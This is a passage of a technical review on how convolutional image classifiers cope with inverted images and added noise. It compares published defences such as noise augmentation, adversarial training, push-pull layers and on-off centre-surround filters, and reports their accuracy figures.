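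Every gradual inversion that applies the same rule to all pixels has this problem. Black starts out darker than white and ends up lighter, so at some point the two must have the same value, and a digit made up of only black and white pixels disappears.

An experimenter could instead invert a growing part of each image, but this would add new edges, as the stripe in MNIST-C does. If the experimenter inverted a growing share of the test images, accuracy would change smoothly, but only because it would be an average of the known accuracies on original and inverted images.

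### Do networks detect edges regardless of colour?

In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) tested whether networks fail on negatives because they don't detect edges independently of colour. They began with 5 × 5 pixel colour patches. Half contained a diagonal edge between two clearly different random colours, and half contained random noise.

A single standard unit, which computes one weighted sum, cannot separate noise patches from edge patches. The difference in brightness between the halves of a patch is close to zero for noise but can be strongly positive or negative for an edge. The noise patches therefore lie in the middle, with edges on all sides, and no flat boundary can divide the two groups. After 1,000 training steps, the single unit was 50.2% accurate, which is chance. A small network with a rectifier and a second layer reached 92.0%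 with one filter and 99.9% with three.

Le and Kayal then tested units in a trained VGG-16 on edges at eight angles. They chose the best threshold for each unit using the test patches themselves, so these accuracies are upper limits. The best units reached about 56% in the first layer, 60% to 63% in the second and 87% to 98% in the third. The network's training data is given as ImageNet in the text but CIFAR-10 in a caption. Some units deep enough to combine several filters can thus detect edges of many colours, but only 18% of all tested units reached 75% accuracy.

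For their main experiment, they designed an unsigned edge unit with the output

Σ_c α_c |w·(p_c − p̄_c)| + b,

where p_c is the patch in colour channel c, p̄_c is its mean and α_c is a positive weight. Subtracting the mean has the same effect as making the filter's weights add up to zero. Inversion then changes only the sign inside the absolute value, so the output stays the same.

They put these units in the first layer of two networks, a small VGG for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs. They also trained networks on images with randomly shifted colours. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The last column again corrects for chance accuracy, which is 0.5% for Tiny ImageNet.

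| Dataset | Network | Ordinary images | Negatives | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 82.8% | 32.7% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour-shift training | 82.3% | 51.3% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unsigned edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 81.1% | 81.1% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 52.4% | 11.6% | 21% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Colour-shift training | 48.6% | 19.7% | 40% |
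| Tiny ImageNet | Unsigned edge units | 44.1% | 42.5% | 96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Both | 42.3% | 41.6% | 98% |

Replacing the first layer removed almost all of the accuracy loss on negatives but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5 to 8 points. The new units discard both the direction of an edge and the absolute colour of a patch, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the standard networks' failure. Discarding absolute colour alone would not have made the first layer insensitive to inversion, because the output of an ordinary zero-sum filter still changes sign when the image is inverted.

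On CIFAR-10, inversion left the edge units' outputs practically unchanged, as the formula predicts. On Tiny ImageNet, the outputs changed by 30% on average, compared with 72% in the second layer of the standard network. Le and Kayal don't explain the 30% change, but zero padding at the image border could produce some of it.

### Filters in opposite pairs

Two ordinary filters with opposite weights, w and −w, can together produce the same output as one unsigned unit. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the rectifier splits the response of such a pair into its positive and negative parts. If a later layer adds the two parts, it gets |w·x|, which inversion does not change when S = 0.

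Trained networks contain pairs of nearly opposite filters. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, matched each filter in AlexNet with the filter most opposite to it. In the first layer, the matched filters were close to exact opposites, much more so than among random filters, but this pattern faded in deeper layers. Shang and colleagues suggest that the network learns both versions because the rectifier discards negative responses.

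In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity* (2023), Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein study a one-filter network that estimates the half-width of a pulse, a block of equal values against a plain background, in a row of 32 pixels. When trained and tested only on light pulses against dark backgrounds, the network had a typical error of 0.54 pixels without noise and 1.07 pixels with noise at σ = 0.04. When the data included both polarities, the error was 1.51 pixels even without noise. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that one filter and one rectifier cannot measure both kinds of pulse. Adding a second convolutional layer removes this limitation.

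Later evidence comes from depthwise networks, which apply each filter to a single channel and mix the channels afterwards. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, sorted millions of trained filters by shape. In ConvNeXt V2, the most common were on-centre filters, which respond to a light spot on a darker surround, and their off-centre opposites. The weights of filters that resembled a first derivative added up to about zero, as the edge derivation assumes.

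Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the variety further and found that most depthwise filters are scaled and shifted copies of eight patterns. A negative scale turns a pattern into its opposite. ConvNeXt may not need separate filters for opposite patterns, because it mixes the channels before it applies its nonlinear function. The mixing weights can compensate for a filter's scale, as Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) note in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*.

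A network can have both kinds of filter and still fail to recognise negatives. Le and Kayal found edge filters with opposite colour transitions in the first layer of a standard CIFAR-10 network, a type of network that scored only 32.7% on negatives. Inversion makes the two filters in a pair swap outputs, much as *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* describes for on-centre and off-centre filters on MNIST. The swap is harmless only if the later layers treat both outputs alike, which depends on what they learned from the training images.

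### Do varied colours soften the loss?

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues attributed the smaller loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 negatives to the varied colours within each class. In their 2018 experiments, the CIFAR-10 network again lost less, keeping 41% of its above-chance accuracy, against 20% for the MNIST network. But Le and Kayal's standard CIFAR-10 network kept only 31%, and their Tiny ImageNet network kept 21% despite the varied colours in that dataset's photographs. The lower Tiny ImageNet figure does not refute the explanation, because that dataset also has many more classes and only 500 training images for each.

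Colour-shift training is a better test because it adds colour variety without changing the dataset or the architecture. It raised the share of accuracy kept under inversion from 31% to 57% on CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 40% on Tiny ImageNet. Colour variety therefore helps, but the natural variety in CIFAR-10 alone still leaves a large loss.

Other training choices can matter as much as the dataset. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using averages over small groups of training images. In 2018, Hosseini and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on negatives from 12.2% to 28.3% on MNIST and from 21.4% to 38.7% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network with batch normalisation was therefore more accurate on negatives than the CIFAR-10 network without it. At test time, batch normalisation usually applies fixed values saved from training, so the gain probably comes from what the network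 learned rather than from any correction of the negatives.

The same researchers also showed that a network can learn to rely on polarity. They trained one on ordinary digits and negatives, but raised each negative's label by one, so that the negative of a 3 was labeled 4. The network gave 99.5% of new negatives the shifted label and none the true label, and still classified 99.5% of ordinary digits correctly.

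Variety in polarity had a much larger effect than variety in colour. When the training set included negatives of nine classes, the network recognised negatives of the tenth with 97.7% accuracy on MNIST and 75.8% on CIFAR-10. These tests used negatives of training images, which may have inflated the results, especially on CIFAR-10. Training on 10,000 negatives worked better when they came from eight digit classes than when they came from four.

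Without batch normalisation, the same training with negatives of only nine classes gave 0% accuracy on MNIST negatives of the tenth class, which was worse than training without negatives. In that training set, a light background always meant that the digit was not from the tenth class, so a network could fit the data perfectly by learning that rule.

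## Which defences keep accuracy up under noise?

Training on noisy images has produced the largest accuracy gains under noise. It raised one ImageNet network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 29% to 67% without lowering its accuracy on clean images. Redesigning a network's first layers usually helps less but requires no noisy training images. Adversarial training has helped on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Several preprocessing methods proposed as protection against adversarial changes made no difference under noise.

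### Training on noisy images

Gaussian augmentation changes the training images and leaves the network as it is. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss L(f_θ(x), y), which is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. With augmentation, training minimises

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ L(f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The two E's are averages over the training images and over the noise. The program usually draws new noise each time it uses an image, so the network almost never trains on the same noisy copy twice.

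Ford and colleagues trained the ImageNet network Inception v3 in this way, choosing σ at random between 0 and 0.4 for each image. Its mean accuracy over the five strengths of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C was 67.5%, against 40.3% for the same design trained on clean images. The benefit carried over to noise that was not in the training. Accuracy rose from 38.7% to 67.5% under shot noise and from 38.0% to 66.4% under impulse noise. (These results are for freshly corrupted images, and the gains were much smaller on the benchmark's stored JPEG files.)

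Stronger training noise slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. The noise in the next table's images appears to have the same mix of strengths as the training noise.

| Highest σ in training | Clean test images | Noisy training images | Noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 75.5% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 85.7% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 65.2% | 54.0% |

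On CIFAR-10, augmentation left a much larger accuracy gap between training and test images. A network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The gap grew from 5 points at σ = 0.025 to 37 points at σ = 0.25, whereas on ImageNet it shrank from 15 points to 11 as the noise increased.

The size of the datasets may explain this. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a large network can memorise each one and recognise it through the noise, but this doesn't help it classify new images. ImageNet has more than a million, and the network could not fit them all under strong noise. The 99.9% figure therefore doesn't show that enough information survives at σ = 0.15 to identify a new image.

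Augmentation also leaves many images close to inputs that the network misclassifies. For about 40% of the test images, a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least one in 1,000 noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, these images lie within 0.31 of it.

### How strong should the training noise be?

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tuned σ. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued training it with noise. Half the images used for each weight update were noisy and half were clean, to protect accuracy on clean images. Training from random weights gave worse results.

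Average accuracy over all ImageNet-C corruptions was highest with training noise of about σ = 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in the benchmark. The table compares the network trained with this noise to others that Rusak and colleagues trained, all tested on the stored JPEG files. The last column gives the average for the 12 non-noise corruptions, such as blur, snow and low contrast.

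| Training noise | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 29% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 58% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian, five strengths from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 67% | 45.2% |
| Learned, independent pixels | 76.0% | 65% | 47.7% |
| Learned, neighbouring pixels related | 76.1% | 65% | 47.0% |

Training at the benchmark's own five strengths gave the highest accuracy under Gaussian noise, 9 points above training at σ = 0.5 alone. This might be because training with only clean images and images at σ = 0.5 leaves out the strengths in between. But training at σ = 0.5 alone raised accuracy more on the other corruptions, so the best choice depends on which corruptions are expected in use.

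Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that training on one kind of noise did not help with other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used far stronger distortions.

The best σ also depends on the images. Rusak and colleagues again found that a value near 0.5 worked best on MNIST-C, where augmentation raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, however, strong training noise was counterproductive. Ford and colleagues' network trained with σ up to 0.1 scored 91.8% under shot noise, while the one trained with σ up to 0.4 scored 84.6%.

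### How many training images need noise?

Adding noise to a small share of the training images may be enough to keep accuracy up under noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* reports on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with noise in 0% to 100% of the training images. The researchers trained ten networks for each combination of share and noise strength (σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), then tested them on images with noise of the same strength.

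Most of the gain came from making the first 5% of the training images noisy (2,250 of 45,000). Raising the share beyond about 10% added little. Clean accuracy stayed fairly stable at σ = 0.1 whatever the share, but at σ = 0.3 and 0.5 it fell as the share grew. A small share of strongly noisy images therefore gives most of the protection, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy than training on noisy images alone.

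Accuracy on noisy test images was lowest at σ = 0.5. The researchers suggest that the training noise may have regularised the network too much, keeping it from fitting the data. A simpler explanation is that the test images had the same strong noise, which made them harder to classify. The study also does not show whether 5% is enough when the test noise differs in strength from the training noise.

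### Training against learned noise

Gaussian noise is far from the most harmful noise that alters each pixel independently. To find something worse, Rusak and colleagues trained a second network, a noise generator, against the classifier. The procedure works as follows:

1. The generator takes random normal values for each pixel and passes them through four layers of 1 × 1 filters. Such a filter covers one pixel at a time, so the noise in one pixel remains independent of the noise in the next.
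2. The program scales the result so that, after clipping, the image has moved a distance of 135. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 moves an ImageNet image about as far.
3. Training alternates between the two networks. The generator's updates raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier's updates lower it.
4. Half of each batch for the classifier is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from saved earlier versions. The older noise stops the classifier from forgetting what it has already learned to resist.
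5. Three times per pass through the training data, a new generator starts from scratch, because an old one can get stuck on a single kind of noise.

To compare the networks, the researchers scaled up a random draw of noise until the classifier made a mistake, then recorded how far the image had moved. The median distance under Gaussian noise was 39 for the undefended ResNet-50, 75 after training at σ = 0.5, and 137 after training on learned noise. After clipping, these distances correspond to a σ of roughly 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

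New generators trained against each finished classifier caused mistakes with much less noise. The median distance at which mistakes occurred was 16 for the undefended network, 32 after Gaussian training and 95 after training on learned noise.

Training on learned noise helped less on ImageNet-C. It gave 65% accuracy under Gaussian noise, better than training at σ = 0.5 but slightly worse than the much simpler mixture of five noise strengths. Leaving out the saved generators lowered average accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 51.1% to 48.9%.

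In another version, the generator had one layer of 3 × 3 filters, so neighbouring pixels received related noise. Some of the patterns looked like snow, and accuracy on the snow corruption was 39%, compared with 36% when each pixel's noise was independent.

### Does adversarial training move the noise curve?

At each step of adversarial training, a search alters the training images, within a small limit per pixel, to raise the network's error as much as it can. The network then learns from the altered images. If this widens the margins, the noise curve should stretch to the right under the half-space account.

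Ford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, both adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation raised the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies of an image are misclassified. Both also increased the distance from the image to the nearest misclassified input. Augmentation had the larger effect on σ, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10-C. Like their benchmark comparison, it leaves out Gaussian noise, but it includes two related kinds, shot noise and speckle noise. Speckle noise is Gaussian noise multiplied by the pixel's value. Each noise column shows an average over five severity levels.

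| Training | Shot noise | Speckle noise | Mildest contrast loss | Severest contrast loss | Severest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 62.8% | 94.7% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 81.8% | 86.7% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 19.4% | 38.0% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 76.5% | 18.0% | 24.0% |

The adversarially trained network was about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary one under noise but 8 points less accurate on images with a slight loss of contrast. It is therefore probably less accurate than the ordinary network at very low noise and more accurate at higher noise, until both approach chance.

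Both defences greatly reduced accuracy under fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%, and augmentation lowered it to below 20%. This may be because a network trained on noise learns to disregard small differences between neighbouring pixels, and lowering the contrast makes real edges just as faint. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

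Augmentation did less damage on ImageNet, where their Inception v3 lost an average of 6 points each on fog and contrast across the severity levels. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained at σ = 0.5, lost 2 points on fog and none on contrast. However, they tested on the stored JPEG files, and the Inception network's average losses also disappeared on those files.

Adversarial training, by contrast, did badly on ImageNet, even under noise. Rusak and colleagues measured 20.5% accuracy under Gaussian noise for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, against 29.3% for a normally trained one. For the deeper ResNet-152, adversarial training made almost no difference under Gaussian noise (35.2% against 35.7%), but accuracy under fog fell from 49.1% to 4.6%.

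The ResNet-50 was less accurate under noise partly because its clean accuracy was only about 60%, some 15 points below the ordinary network's. But it also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under noise, about 34% compared with 39% for the ordinary network. Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, which thresholds its pixels, also fails under strong noise, so resistance to small adversarial changes doesn't guarantee better accuracy under noise. It isn't clear why the effect differs so much between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

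### Push-pull layers

Some researchers have instead built noise tolerance into the network, so that it can train on clean images alone. Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2019), in *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the first convolutional layer with one modelled on certain neurons in the brain's visual cortex. Each filter k in this layer has the output

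ReLU(k ∗ x) − α ReLU(−k↑ ∗ x),

where ∗ means sliding the filter over the image, ReLU is the rectified linear unit, and k↑ is an enlarged copy of k. The first term is the "push" and the second the "pull". The network learns only k, so the layer adds no parameters. In the main experiments, the enlarged filter was twice the size of the original and α was 1.

At an edge that matches k, the enlarged filter with reversed weights gives a negative response, which the rectifier sets to zero, so the pull subtracts nothing. In a flat but noisy area, the push and the pull both have a positive average after rectification, so subtracting the pull cancels some or all of the false signal.

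The researchers tested a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with noise that was not in the training:

| σ | Ordinary first layer | Push-pull first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| 0.03 | 85.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.07 | 48.6% | 63.2% |
| 0.10 | 29.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.14 | 18.6% | 25.9% |

A gain of 14 or 15 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy is useful, but augmentation does far better. Ford and colleagues trained networks with the same WRN-28-10 design on noisy images, and these scored 90.4% at σ = 0.075 and 77.5% at σ = 0.15.

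The push-pull layer's gains also varied between tasks. On CIFAR-100, they never exceeded 6 percentage points, and the layer slightly lowered accuracy at the strongest noise levels. Strisciuglio and colleagues also tested the layer in four versions of the small network LeNet-5 on MNIST at σ = 0.45. It raised one version's accuracy from 73.9% to 87.2% but lowered another's from 86.2% to 85.1%.

### Defective convolutions

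In *Defective Convolutional Networks*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) randomly selected most of the units in a network's early layers before training and kept their output at zero during both training and testing. Dropout, a common training method, instead switches off a new random set of units at each training step and none at test time.

The missing units break up fine texture, so the network has to rely more on shape. To check this, Luo and colleagues cut ImageNet photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys an object's shape but keeps its texture. They used only photographs that both an ordinary ResNet-18 and the defective version had classified correctly before shuffling. The ordinary network still recognised 84% of the shuffled images, and the defective one recognised 57%.

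The noise test used CIFAR-10 images to compare an ordinary network with a "defective" ResNet-18, which kept only 10% of the units in its early layers. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply once the noise's standard deviation, σ, passed 0.03. The defective network stayed accurate up to about 0.06 and then declined more slowly.

That comparison makes the defence look better than it is, because it included only images that all the tested networks classified correctly without noise. On the full set of clean images, the defective network scored 87.7% and the ordinary one 95.3%, so the ordinary network would have been more accurate overall at low noise levels.

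### Lateral inhibition

In November 2026, Cohen and Gilmore described a layer that regulates each unit according to its neighbours. The rule comes from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In their small convolutional network, the output of a unit is

(1 − z) B(m) + z S(m).

Here z is the unit's ordinary output, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and m is the average of the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input. B and S are curves that training cannot change. B peaks where m is near 5/8, and S peaks where m is near 3/8. A unit that is off (z = 0) follows B, and a unit that is fully on (z = 1) follows S.

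Because m is an average of eight values, a single noisy pixel has little influence on it.

Cohen and Gilmore trained on images without added noise and tested with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise at the five ImageNet-C strengths. Lateral inhibition raised the average accuracy of the small network from 76.4% to 91.7% on MNIST and by 33 points on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. It lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point on each dataset.

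The gain was smaller in a 40-layer wide residual network, whose accuracy on the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C rose from 68.8% to 74.8%. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.8 points higher. A fully connected network, however, was less accurate under noise with lateral inhibition than without it (85.2% against 97.1%) when both versions trained for the same time.

The Game of Life rule seems to contribute little to noise tolerance. Cohen and Gilmore replaced it with a blend of 95% neighbour average, taken from the layer's input, and 5% ordinary output. This version scored 90.9% under noise on MNIST, within a point of the full method, although its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower. Smoothing the layer's output instead of its input gave only 83.4%, measured in a single trained network.

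Most of the benefit therefore comes from passing on a smoothed copy of the input. Cohen and Gilmore did not compare the method with Gaussian augmentation, so it is unclear whether it would help a network already trained on noise. Cohen has applied for a patent on the method.

### Removing the noise before classification

A denoiser placed in front of a classifier lets the classifier stay as it is. The strongest current denoisers are diffusion models, networks that learn to undo noise added in many small steps. After t steps, the diffusion model's training image is

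xₜ = √ᾱₜ (x + δ), where δ has standard deviation σₜ = √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ)

and ᾱₜ is a number that shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. To clean an image with known noise σ, the program finds the step at which σₜ = σ, multiplies the image by √ᾱₜ and starts denoising from there.

Running the remaining steps one at a time is slow and lets errors build up, so the result can differ substantially from the clean image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes an alternative that estimates the clean image in a single step. It is used there for randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds noise of known strength to obtain a guarantee against small adversarial changes. In an ordinary noise test, the image is already noisy, so the program would have to be given the noise strength σ or estimate it.

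Denoising may help least when the noise is weak. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) trained a denoiser on 100,000 photographs of faces and measured how close its output came to the clean image. The denoiser had limited ability to remove small disturbances. A model trained on only 100 faces restored those faces almost perfectly but moved new faces farther from their clean originals. A denoiser can therefore alter an image that the classifier would have classified correctly.

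The classifier can also guide the denoising. In *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026), one diffusion process restores the image while another estimates the class scores, and each guides the other. This was consistently more accurate than denoising first and then classifying. But the noise in those tests replaced 15% or 30% of the pixels with random values, so the advantage may differ in size when noise is added to every pixel.

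### Adapting to the test images

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to the images it receives, without using their labels. The simplest method changes the mean and standard deviation that batch normalisation saved for each channel during training.

Noise makes these stored values wrong by adding about σ²‖w‖² to the variance of a first-layer filter's response. The normalised values then spread more widely than those the next layers were trained on. Replacing the stored values with the mean and variance of the current test batch restores the usual range, but cannot recover detail hidden by the noise.

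*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, also describes TENT, which adjusts the network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predicted probabilities. Entropy is high when the probability is spread across many classes.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that TENT raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 86.9% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 56.5% to 81.4% at severity 5, averaged over all 15 corruptions. These averages include blur, weather and other changes, so the gain under Gaussian noise alone could be larger or smaller.

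Adaptation needs a reasonably large batch of similar images, because a few images give a poor estimate of the mean and variance. Researchers commonly use batches of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, whereas a deployed system may receive one image at a time. MixNorm, another method in the survey, predicts the mean and variance for each image and refines them with a running average over earlier images.

### Preprocessing that failed the noise test

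Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences against adversarial changes on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise. All but one of them simply alter the image before an ordinary classifier sees it:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels.
- JPEG compression discards some of the fine detail.
- Pixel deflection replaces some pixels with nearby ones.
- Total variation minimisation rebuilds the image with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels.
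- Random resizing and padding changes the image's size and position.
- Representation-guided denoising uses a network trained to make the classifier's internal response match its response to the clean image.

None of these defences improved accuracy under noise, but an ImageNet network trained on noise with σ up to 0.4 did much better. Other researchers had already found that the same defences do not really protect against adversarial changes. The defences had looked effective because they disabled the usual method of attack.

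That method follows the gradient, which describes how the network's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. A defence can disable it by rounding pixels to, for example, eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The search stops because it has no direction to follow, even though misclassified images are still close by. An attacker can get past this by, for instance, estimating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

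Random noise exposes the problem because generating it doesn't require the gradient. If a defence doubled an image's margin from 0.233 to 0.466, the half-space formula predicts that the error rate at σ = 0.1 would fall from 1% to about 0.00016%. When accuracy under noise does not improve, the margins have probably not widened. The test also takes little compute, whereas finding the exact distance to the nearest mistake is intractable for large networks.

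The noise test can still fail a defence that works, as it does with Madry and colleagues' MNIST network.

Passing the noise test is even weaker evidence of security, because the test measures how often random changes cause a mistake, and an attacker needs to find only one change that does. Luo and colleagues' defective networks did well under noise and against attacks computed on other networks. But a version that kept 30% of its early units was right only 2.9% of the time when the attacker used the network's gradients and could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels.

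Training on learned noise also leaves networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. After this training, Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 tolerated about 3.5 times as much Gaussian noise, measured by distance. But an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, reduced its accuracy from 75.7% to 28.6%. Under the same attack, the undefended network scored 18.1% and an adversarially trained one scored 58.5%.

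## Which defences help under inversion, and do noise defences carry over?

Training on both ordinary images and negatives removes most of the accuracy loss under inversion, and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images only slightly. A pair of fixed filters with opposite signs raised accuracy on inverted MNIST digits from 29% to 94% without any negatives in training. There is little evidence that noise defences also help under inversion. One family of noise defences works by making filters more selective for polarity, and a model that tolerated noise very well scored only 24% on partly inverted digits.

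### On-centre and off-centre filters

The network in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* has two fixed filters modelled on cells in the retina. The on-centre filter responds to a light spot on a darker surround. Its weight at distance ρ from the middle is

D(ρ) = (A/γ²) exp(−ρ²/(2γ²s²)) − A exp(−ρ²/(2s²)),

which is a narrow bell curve minus a wide one. Here s sets the width of the filter, γ is the size of the centre relative to the surround, and A scales the weights so that the positive ones add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. The off-centre filter is −D and responds to a dark spot on a lighter surround. Both ignore uniform brightness, because their weights add up to zero.

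For photographs, the researchers split some early layers into two parallel pathways, each with half the original filters. They added the on-centre response to one pathway and the off-centre response to the other, then joined the pathways. The design had no more trainable parameters than the plain network. For MNIST, they used 3 × 3 filters instead of 5 × 5.

They trained each network six times on ordinary MNIST digits and tested it on ordinary and inverted ones:

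| Network | Ordinary digits | Inverted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.1 ± 0.2% | 29.0 ± 10.1% |
| One fixed filter, on-centre only | 99.2 ± 0.1% | 35.7 ± 4.9% |
| On-centre and off-centre filters | 99.1 ± 0.2% | 93.9 ± 1.2% |

Under inversion, the on-off network kept 94% of its above-chance accuracy, while the plain network kept 21%. The paper attributes this to the two filters swapping outputs when the image is inverted, but nothing in training on ordinary digits makes the later layers treat the two outputs alike.

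A detail in the supplement may resolve this. The MNIST version apparently feeds the network the sum of the two responses. Because the filters are exact opposites, their raw responses would sum to zero, so the program presumably rectifies each one first. The sum is then |w·x|, the same unsigned response that Le and Kayal built into their edge units, and inversion leaves it unchanged except near the image border. If so, the fixed filters removed polarity from that part of the network's input rather than helping the network learn about it.

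### The on-off design under noise

The noise tests used NORB rather than MNIST. NORB is a set of photographs of toys in five categories, so chance accuracy is 20%. The training set contained 4,050 images, all taken under one lighting condition.

| Network | No noise | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.4% | 85.8% | 70.0% | 35.5% | 26.5% |
| Plain, trained with dropout | 89.2% | 87.5% | 80.8% | 66.5% | 42.2% |
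| One fixed filter, on-centre only | 91.0% | 77.9% | 49.0% | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| On-centre and off-centre filters | 93.3% | 91.3% | 84.2% | 76.2% | 70.4% |

(The paper labels these noise levels σ in a table but calls them variances in a graph. If they are variances, the strongest noise has σ = 0.45.)

At the strongest noise level, the on-off network scored 44 points higher than the plain network. The network with only an on-centre filter did worse than the plain one at the two weaker noise levels, so a centre-surround filter does not protect against noise by itself. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of adding the second filter.

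The gain was much smaller in a ResNet-34 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. At σ = 0.05, accuracy was 44.8% with the on-off filters and 40.2% without them, but the network with the filters was already 1.7 points more accurate on clean images.

These results make the on-off design one of the few defences with published gains under both noise and inversion. However, no single trained network was tested on both, and the version tested on inversion seems to combine its filters differently from the version tested on noise.

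### Adding or subtracting opposite filters

Several noise defences, such as the push-pull layer of Strisciuglio and colleagues, also use pairs of opposite filters, but they subtract the two responses instead of adding them. The earlier six-pixel edge, with the filter (−1, 0, +1) and its opposite, shows why this difference matters. The last row gives average responses to a flat area with noise at σ = 0.1.

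| Input | Filter, rectified | Opposite filter, rectified | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from dark to light | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Same edge, inverted | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Flat area with noise | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0 |

Adding the responses keeps the output for an edge the same under inversion but doubles the average false signal from noise. Subtracting them cancels the average false signal but makes each unit more sensitive to polarity, because an inverted edge now produces a strong negative output where an ordinary rectified filter would produce zero.

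This calculation is for one filter, and a whole network might still cope if it also contains units for the opposite polarity. Real push-pull layers also differ from this simple pair. *PushPull-Net* (Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues, 2024) replaced the first layer of a ResNet with filters whose "pull" part has the weights −w + w_max + w_min, where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights in w. This equals −w only when w_max = −w_min. The new layer also averages the pull over neighbouring positions, and training sets the pull's strength.

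Combined with PRIME, which varies the training images, their ResNet-50 had an average error of 49.95% over the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Those corruptions don't include inversion, so the benchmark would not show whether the layer reduces accuracy on inverted images.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) also describes rectifying the outputs of on-centre and off-centre filters and subtracting one from the other. If the filters are exact opposites, the difference equals the on-centre filter's response before rectification, or its negative, so inversion flips its sign.

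A front end can thus be insensitive to brightness without being insensitive to polarity. A clear case is the preprocessing proposed by Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*. From the image y they subtract the average of several blurred copies:

z = y − (y₁ + … + y_d)/d,

where yᵢ is the image after i rounds of blurring. In a uniform area z is zero whatever the brightness. Inverting the image turns every yᵢ into 1 − yᵢ, so the ones cancel and z becomes −z. The network receives the same contrasts with every sign reversed.

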